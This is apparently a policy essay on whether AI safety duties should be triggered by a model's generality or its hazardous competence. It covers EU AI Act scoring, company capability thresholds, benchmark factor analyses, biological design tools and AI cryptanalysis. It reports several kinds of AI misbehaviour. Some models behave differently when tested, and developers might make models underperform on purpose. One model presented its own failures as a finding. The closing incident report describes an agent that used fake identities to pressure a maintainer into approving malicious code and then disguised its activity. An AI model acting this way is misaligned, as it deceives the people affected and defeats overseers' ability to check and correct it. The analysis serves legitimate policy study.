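| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No | No |
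| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 15 models, eight pass with a threshold of 3.5, four with 4.0 and only one with 4.5. Burden and colleagues do not recommend a legal threshold, but they say that 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own results, so it would narrowly miss that threshold.

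With a threshold of 4.0, the largest Llama model would not count as general-purpose and so would be exempt from the safety duties, even though its training compute is well above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The much smaller DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters would pass. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step, and it probably did well because it could solve harder questions rather than more kinds of task than the largest Llama. On this scale, moving from 4 to 5 always requires success at harder questions. The framework therefore measures competence in four broad areas and counts a model as general if it is competent enough in enough of them. This is a fair reading of the Act, which requires both breadth and competence, but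 it means that a high score doesn't show breadth alone.

A developer might deliberately make its model underperform to avoid the Act's duties, so Burden and colleagues call for controlled test conditions. They also want evaluators to decide in advance which tools a model may use, since a calculator or web search can greatly extend what it can do.

### Two models with the same average

Burden and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean of the scores with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise weak domains more. The choice made little difference for the 15 real models, generally less than 0.1, because most of them were about equally good in every domain. It could matter much more for a model whose scores vary more between domains.

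Suppose model A scores 3 in each of the four domains, and model B scores 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both have an arithmetic mean of 3. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, is 0 for A and 2 for B.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean of at least 3 | Covered (3) | Covered (3) |
| Geometric mean of at least 3 | Covered (3) | Not covered (about 2.2) |
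| Harmonic mean of at least 3 | Covered (3) | Not covered (about 1.7) |
| At least 3 in every domain | Covered | Not covered |
| At least 3 in three of the four domains | Covered | Not covered |
| At least 3 in two of the four domains | Covered | Covered |
| At least 5 in any domain | Not covered | Covered |

A generality test that requires at least a 3 in every domain covers only A, while a competence test that requires a 5 in at least one domain covers only B. The two models have the same arithmetic mean, so a law based on it would ignore the difference between being fairly good at everything and being excellent at a few things. Neither profile measures hazardous competence, which needs different tests.

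Burden and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a model to pass in three domains out of four, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. A model that is weak in one domain could still pass under this rule, but B, which is weak in two, would fail.

The standard deviation of a model's scores across domains depends on where evaluators draw the boundaries between those domains. If they regrouped the questions so that every domain combined one of B's strengths with one of its weaknesses, B might score close to 3 in all four. Its standard deviation would then fall to almost 0, and it would pass the test of generality even though its abilities hadn't changed.

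## What competence means in an AI model and how it is measured

A test of competence can measure how well a model does on average, how close it comes to the best models of the day, or how good it is at something dangerous. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

An average can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous ability. Suppose an evaluator averages a model's scores on twenty tests, one of which is finding exploitable software flaws. If the score on that test jumps from 20 to 80 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 3 points.

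Dangerous abilities don't always improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the document. In biology the two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to conclude Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons experts.

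### Moving and fixed standards

The upper tier of the EU AI Act uses a relative standard, which rises whenever somebody releases a better model. A fixed standard, such as "can help a novice make a known biological weapon", changes only when somebody rewrites it.

Suppose a model can do serious harm if it scores 55 or more on a test of some dangerous skill. One rule covers every new model that scores within 10 points of the best model, and another covers every new model that scores at least 55.

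| Year | Best model's score | Relative rule covers | Fixed rule covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 30 | 20 and above | 55 and above (no models yet) |
| 2026 | 62 | 52 and above | 55 and above |
| 2028 | 90 | 80 and above | 55 and above |

Both rules cover a model that scores 60 in 2026. If another company releases an equally dangerous model in 2028, only the fixed rule covers it. In 2024, the relative rule needlessly covers a model that scores 25 and can't do much harm.

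A relative rule has some advantages. It keeps the number of covered models manageable, while a fixed rule covers more models each year as the technology spreads. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which abilities will be dangerous, and the most advanced models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has thought of.

Fixed standards are hard to keep fixed because many of them concern how much a model helps, which depends on what people could do without it. If every attacker already has a good chatbot, a slightly better one adds little, but a series of small additions could make attackers much more capable without any single model seeming to matter. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise evaluators to compare any increase in risk with an appropriate base case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling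 Policy* (2026) suggests that the base case for its threshold on new weapons be a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

The danger of a given ability can also change. A model that can exploit a particular software flaw becomes less dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, so even a fixed threshold needs occasional review.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of hazardous competence at which stronger safeguards are required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of such a policy in September 2023, and it is now in version 3.4. OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds "critical capability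 levels". Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that reaching a threshold in any of the three triggers stronger security and controls on release.

A company has to name a harm before it can write a threshold for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Raman and colleagues propose a longer list that also includes deception, manipulation, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They argue that a narrow focus on future catastrophes distracts from the damage that current models do, sometimes in combination with small specialised tools. Their list may be right for AI policy as a whole, but discrimination is difficult to turn into a capability threshold because a model doesn't have to be especially competent to discriminate, and a less competent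 model may well do it more.

The next step is to describe the ability that would make the harm possible, including who would use the model. "Can help make a biological weapon" is too vague, because a model that is useless to a professional virologist might help a student a lot.

The company then chooses tests. Toh and Jain rank three indicators of capability in order of increasing cost and accuracy: training compute, benchmark scores, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These evaluations include tests of how much a model helps people with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Toh and Jain think they should carry the most weight in deciding which models need the tightest restrictions on access.

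Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. In 2024 it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, on the grounds that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. The current policy does not specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets evaluators use the best tests available, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict or check the decision.

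Setting a competence threshold means deciding how much capability is too much. OpenAI uses two levels: "High" capability is enough to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability is enough to introduce unprecedented new ones. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, set with a margin of safety below the level that would be intolerable because estimates of risk are so uncertain.

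Some thresholds depend on effects in the world instead of test scores. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Such a threshold avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, but the company may not discover that it has crossed the threshold until progress has already sped up.

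The last step is to attach safeguards. At OpenAI, the requirements for a "High" rating vary by area, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For biology and chemistry, the rating requires security controls and, if outsiders can use the model, safeguards against misuse. Cybersecurity has the same requirements, and probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses the model widely internally. For self-improvement, the rating requires only security controls.

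In 2025 the framework did not yet specify responses to "Critical" capability. By August 2026, tests of an upcoming model, Astra, had led OpenAI to announce in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity.

It takes much less evidence to conclude that a model's danger cannot be ruled out than to show that the model is dangerous. A law with a competence trigger would have to choose which of these findings brings its safeguards into force. If it required proof of danger, a model whose danger was uncertain could be released without them. For a borderline model, this choice could matter more than the level of competence at which the threshold is set.

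### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The imagined user is a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but lacks one of the few people in the world, perhaps hundreds, with the expertise to design a new weapon and see it through to use. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for that person.

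A model could reach the CB-1 threshold by explaining published methods clearly and patiently, whereas CB-2 requires good judgement about ideas that nobody has tried. A model could lack that judgement even if it knew the whole literature.

Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for models at CB-1. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that the whole industry secure CB-2 models against well-funded attackers, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

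Anthropic published these judgements in 2026:

| Model | Date | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | CB-1 but not CB-2, a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | Limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
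| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not CB-2 |

These ratings are for the model without the safeguards that most users encounter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

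A model can be a serious concern even if it falls below CB-2. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both thresholds, although it had concluded that the model reached only CB-1. The article proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. These would make Anthropic's decisions about models between the thresholds easier to predict.

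The evidence on Mythos 5.2 relies heavily on human judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

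But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic's tests therefore found that the model saved a lot of time but showed poor scientific judgement, and CB-2 depends mainly on that judgement.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have met that threshold. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

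*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's case on the earlier model relied mostly on tests with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 the reviewers knew of was from May. Tests with people are probably more realistic, but they would be slow and expensive for a regulator to repeat for every model.

Anthropic also controls the wording of the thresholds. It revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May, two weeks before it published its judgement on Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The revision may well have improved the definition, but a legislature would be unlikely to let a company reword a legal threshold so soon before applying it to its own product.

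### From test scores to real effects

A model that correctly answers questions about laboratory work may not help anyone do the work. A novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the answer, or may lack the manual skill to carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks.

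Only four people in the group with language models succeeded (about 5%), compared with five in the internet group (about 7%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

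The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, even though such models did well on written biology tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few participants succeeded that the difference would not have been statistically significant even if twice as many had succeeded with models as without them.

It also can't settle whether Anthropic is right to treat its 2026 models as having reached CB-1. All the models in the table above are newer than those in the trial, and Anthropic's threshold concerns people with some technical training. Measuring how much current models help would require a similar trial with them, and they would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared.

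Raman and colleagues similarly argue that, in company frameworks, testing a model's capabilities does not replace estimating the risk. A company that sets a capability threshold has implicitly decided how much risk to tolerate, even if it never states a probability of harm. Lawmakers who copied the threshold would adopt that risk tolerance.

### Why measured competence is a lower bound

A model that passes a fair test has the ability being tested, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation makes a model look less competent than it is.

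In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

The effect of best-of-N can be large. If a model finds a working attack in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. A test that allows one attempt would therefore greatly understate the chance of success for an attacker who can make twenty.

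Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether they got into the system. In biology, checking each answer might take weeks in a laboratory, so extra attempts help less. The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on the type of harm. Anthropic's early policy set it at a fixed 1% of compute, but in 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make.

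Better tools can also make a model more capable after its release. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. If Anthropic or a customer fixed those problems, the same model might do better on the same task.

Users can change a model much more when the developer lets them download it. Toh and Jain describe how users can train the model on new data, merge it with other models or build it into an agent. They cite research in which less than $200 of computing was enough to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They conclude that tests of the original model don't apply to modified versions, which nobody has to test before using them.

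Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

Test scores can also overstate competence. Toh and Jain mention contamination, in which test questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. The model may then score well because it remembers the answers, even if it couldn't solve a new problem. The trial with novices suggests that even real competence on a written test can exaggerate how much a model helps in practice. If the test is sound, a score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do at the tested task, but not on the harm it would cause.

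Regulators can allow for weak elicitation by setting the legal threshold below the dangerous level. If models become dangerous at a score of 60, and ordinary testing might underestimate scores by 15 points, regulators could set the threshold at 45. That threshold would also cover some harmless models whose true scores are between 45 and 60.

Nobody knows how to calculate the right margin. Anthropic's original policy required testing to show that a model would stay safely below a threshold even if its effective training compute grew sixfold. The company dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support it.

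## Whether breadth and competence come apart in practice

The choice between a generality trigger and a competence trigger matters only if AI systems are often broad without being competent, or the reverse. Most of the evidence comes from studies of whether a language model that does well on one test also does well on others.

### Scores that rise together

The main method, factor analysis, comes from psychology. It divides the differences between test-takers' scores into a part that the tests share and a part specific to each test. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI, treating each language model as a test-taker and each task as a test question.

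Studies usually report how much of the variance (the spread of scores between models) the largest shared factor explains. This percentage depends partly on the number of tests. In principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, if there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

r + (1 − r)/K.

Even if five tests were unrelated, their first principal component would explain 20% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.875, it would explain 90%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the figure is usually 40–60% when people take batteries of mental tests.

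The results for language models vary a lot, partly because researchers choose very different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses popular benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers areas of creativity, including storytelling. *CogBattery* (2026) gives models tasks that psychologists use on people, such as memory tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two studies, one by Ryan Burnell and others (2023) and one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024).

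| Study | Language models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Psychologists' tasks | 39% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | Five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | Ten popular benchmarks | 75% |
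| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | Twelve benchmarks | About 66% |
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | A standard collection of language tasks | 33% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different versions of the method. Burnell and others found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), but comprehension correlated with the other two, so their result differs less from the later ones than one would expect from the 33% figure.

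*CogBattery* is harder to reconcile with the rest. Its results may differ because AI companies work on coding, mathematics and general knowledge at once, so scores on the popular benchmarks improve together, while few train a model for a psychologist's memory test.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives several reasons why the high figures may exaggerate how closely abilities are linked. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, so even unrelated skills would correlate in a sample that spans several years. Language models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers optimise for well-known benchmarks.

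The same paper compares models from the same period, which should reduce the effect of time. On four benchmarks, the largest factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to sell specialised reasoning models. Abilities may be becoming less correlated, but the first group had only eight models and the second had four. The much larger sample of 156 models, which included recent ones, still produced a single factor.

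Even if a common factor explains 75% of the variance in models' scores on a test, predictions based on it will typically miss by half the standard deviation of those scores (the square root of the remaining 0.25). A regulator who inferred a model's hacking skill from its general ability would therefore sometimes be badly wrong.

More importantly for the choice of trigger, a high correlation means that language models range from weak at everything to strong at everything, which suggests that few are very good at one thing and bad at the rest. But it does not rule out broad, weak models, because a model that can attempt every task and does them all badly also fits the pattern.

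The main weakness of these studies is that they include only language models, so they cannot show how many narrow systems are strong. A chess engine or a protein-structure predictor cannot take a general-knowledge exam, so researchers never include one. If they included such systems and scored them zero on every test they could not attempt, the correlations would fall.

### Uneven abilities in the best models

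Other research finds that language models' abilities are more uneven than the single factor suggests. *DEPART* (2026) compared models on tests in many languages. On tests of language understanding, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variance, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on another. On reasoning tests, however, a good score in mathematics was a poor guide to common sense. Models typically differed from the overall average by about 6 percentage points, but a model's score on a particular benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its overall level would predict.

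Visual puzzles are another exception. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found almost no correlation (0.09) between models' scores on abstract picture puzzles and their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, though it tested only a handful of models this way.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on Epoch's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

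A task scored at 65% still counts as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at tasks that required judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

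In November, Hong (2026) reported on the companies' next models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch's own tasks, though, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

A few tasks from one small organisation aren't enough to rank models precisely, and some of the 17-point gap may be due to chance. But the gap is large enough to suggest that two models with the same benchmark average can differ a lot in usefulness.

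Comparisons by subject show smaller differences. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly in software engineering.

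Freelance work is harder for all of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often models completed real projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as a paid professional. Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best result when the benchmark came out was 2.5%. These three models are older than the ones Epoch tested.

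The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this mixture "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

This unevenness rarely changes whether a trigger covers a frontier model, since these models are all broad and each is excellent at many things. It matters more if a law uses ordinary competence as a stand-in for hazardous competence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The same model failed to meet Epoch's standard for office work. A law that covered only models that can do office work reliably would have missed this one, despite its skill at exploiting software.

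### Narrow and strong: biological design tools

The clearest examples of narrow but capable systems with hazardous uses are in biology. Biological design tools predict or generate molecules such as proteins, and scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines. Some could also help a skilled person make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy it was to obtain, so developers did not seem to restrict access to the more dangerous ones.

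The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. These figures probably come from the same assessment, in which case they correspond to 13 of 57 tools, eight of them fully open source. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

"High potential for misuse" is a judgement based on what a tool could contribute and how easily people can get it, not a measurement of how much it would help an attacker. The attacker would also need laboratory skills that the tool does not teach. But the analysts examined only about 5% of the tools they had identified, so the rest may include dangerous ones.

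A 2022 experiment showed that a tool built for a good purpose can also be competent at something hazardous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a model for discovering medicines that normally penalized molecules it predicted would be toxic. They changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead, and within hours it had generated thousands of candidates that it rated as highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, so the experiment showed only what the model could propose.

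A generality trigger would not cover the drug-discovery model or most of the other biological tools, because they are too narrow. Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but this was an exception for one field.

### General models that do specialist work

Narrow systems may become a less important source of danger if general models learn to do the same things. The best evidence comes from codebreaking, which during the Second World War required Colossus, a machine that could do almost nothing else. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how a general model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a modern cryptographic scheme.

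HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was then a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on, which let it search for the secret key much faster.

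For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long to get the promised security. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not put any real system at risk.

Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The project took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

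That last detail matters for safety rules because cryptanalysis used to require a specialist, and here a general model supplied most of the expertise. But $100,000 and an Anthropic researcher are more than most attackers have, and one success does not show how often the model fails. Anthropic also reports an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to become confident the attack was correct.

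Several models have this skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and each broke between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in the next tier. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

General models are less advanced in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how they design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 attached (10.9%), including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model,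 reported a 19% success rate.

The two success rates may reflect different targets and methods, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 also had help from a specialised model, which chose the amino acids for each shape and selected which designs to test. In a separate computer test, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but a newer internal OpenAI model did better, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the requirements compared with 27.8%. Nobody had yet confirmed that result in a laboratory.

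Other researchers are combining the two kinds of model from the start. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a single model that processes ordinary language and protein sequences together, so it can both answer questions about biology and design proteins. A regulator might struggle to decide whether such a model is narrow or general.

If these trends continue, a generality trigger will miss fewer of the most dangerous models. This already seems to be true in cybersecurity, where the leading models are general and the narrow hacking program in the earlier examples is still hypothetical. In biology, specialised tools remain better at some tasks, and people who have downloaded them can keep using them however capable general models become. General models can also make narrow tools more dangerous by operating them for people who couldn't use them on their own.

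### Broad and weak: small language models

Small open language models are the main examples of broad but weak systems, and several studies have measured how closely their competence correlates with size.

In *CogBattery*, a model's score on the largest factor correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of its parameter count, so size can account for about 64% of the differences in scores (the square of the correlation). Older studies found a weaker relationship. By the same calculation, size accounted for about half of the differences in comprehension in the 2023 study, and Ilić and Gignac put its share of their general factor at 25%.

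Small models are therefore weaker on average, but size alone is an unreliable guide to competence. In Burden and colleagues' tests for the EU, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters ranked above a Llama model with 405 billion. A rule that exempted all small models would exempt some fairly competent ones.

The best open models are large, so small models should also not be confused with open ones. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the leading open model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, by about spring 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

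## The argument for triggering duties by generality

If a model is general, its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Supporters of a generality trigger consider this a reason to impose safety duties even if nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list the uses of a general model in advance, so rules written for particular uses will miss some.
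2. The developer is often the only party able to examine the model before it spreads into many products.
3. A general model can combine skills, such as planning, coding and persuasion, in ways that no test of a single task covers.
4. A developer knows before training that it is building a general model, so duties can start early.

### Uses that nobody listed

The EU first tried to regulate AI by its uses. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned some uses and set strict rules for a list of high-risk uses, in areas such as immigration, education and critical infrastructure. The Commission estimated that the high-risk uses would make up no more than 5–15% of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk and how its developer had to test it.

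Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that this approach was out of date from the start. GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, had come out in June 2020. They mention researchers who used a language model not built for criminal justice to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

General models also do harm in settings that a list of high-stakes decisions would probably leave out. Some lawyers filed briefs that cited court cases a chatbot had invented. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged a man who was planning to kill the Queen of England.

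One objection is that a law can name harms instead of listing uses. Wang and colleagues point out that existing laws govern hiring, lending and housing. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies whether employers rely on a chatbot, a spreadsheet or their own judgment.

This is a good answer for harms that a court can put right afterwards, but not for an engineered pandemic. The premise is therefore most persuasive for severe, irreversible harms. Even there, it shows only that lists of uses are incomplete. A law could avoid that problem by listing dangerous abilities instead of uses, regardless of how general the model is.

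### Who can examine the model

Under the 2021 draft, organisations that deployed a general model for a high-risk use would have had to do much of the work of making it safe. Boine and Rolnick expected most of these organisations to be local public bodies, such as schools, courts and emergency services. To comply, a school would have needed the training data (to check whether it represented the school's pupils), enough technical information to document the model, and the expertise to fine-tune it. Few schools have any of these, but the developer already has the data and the expertise.

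A model's developer usually doesn't know how customers will use it. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation leaves out the instructions, users and institutions that determine whether it does harm. For example, a model that answers medical questions accurately in a test might still mislead patients if a hospital sets it up badly.

This objection is right about hospitals, but some dangers depend much less on the setting. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a nerve agent even if it doesn't know which companies will buy the model.

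The premise would be more accurate if it said that developers control who can examine a model before it spreads. The word "only" is too strong because outside bodies also test models, though they often need the developer's cooperation, for example to switch off safeguards that would hide what the model can do. Anyone can examine an open model after its release, but by then the developer can't take it back.

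The premise also applies to some narrow models. The developer of a specialised system often works closely with its customer, so both know what the system is for and can share responsibility. But if a laboratory publishes a protein-design tool online, only the laboratory could have examined it before release. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also asks why companies that build on narrow models should not receive the same information as those that build on general ones. The premise is therefore a good reason to put duties on developers, but a weaker one for singling out developers of general models.

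### Skills in combination

The best evidence that combined skills matter comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge in which each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

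On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. In the worst case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

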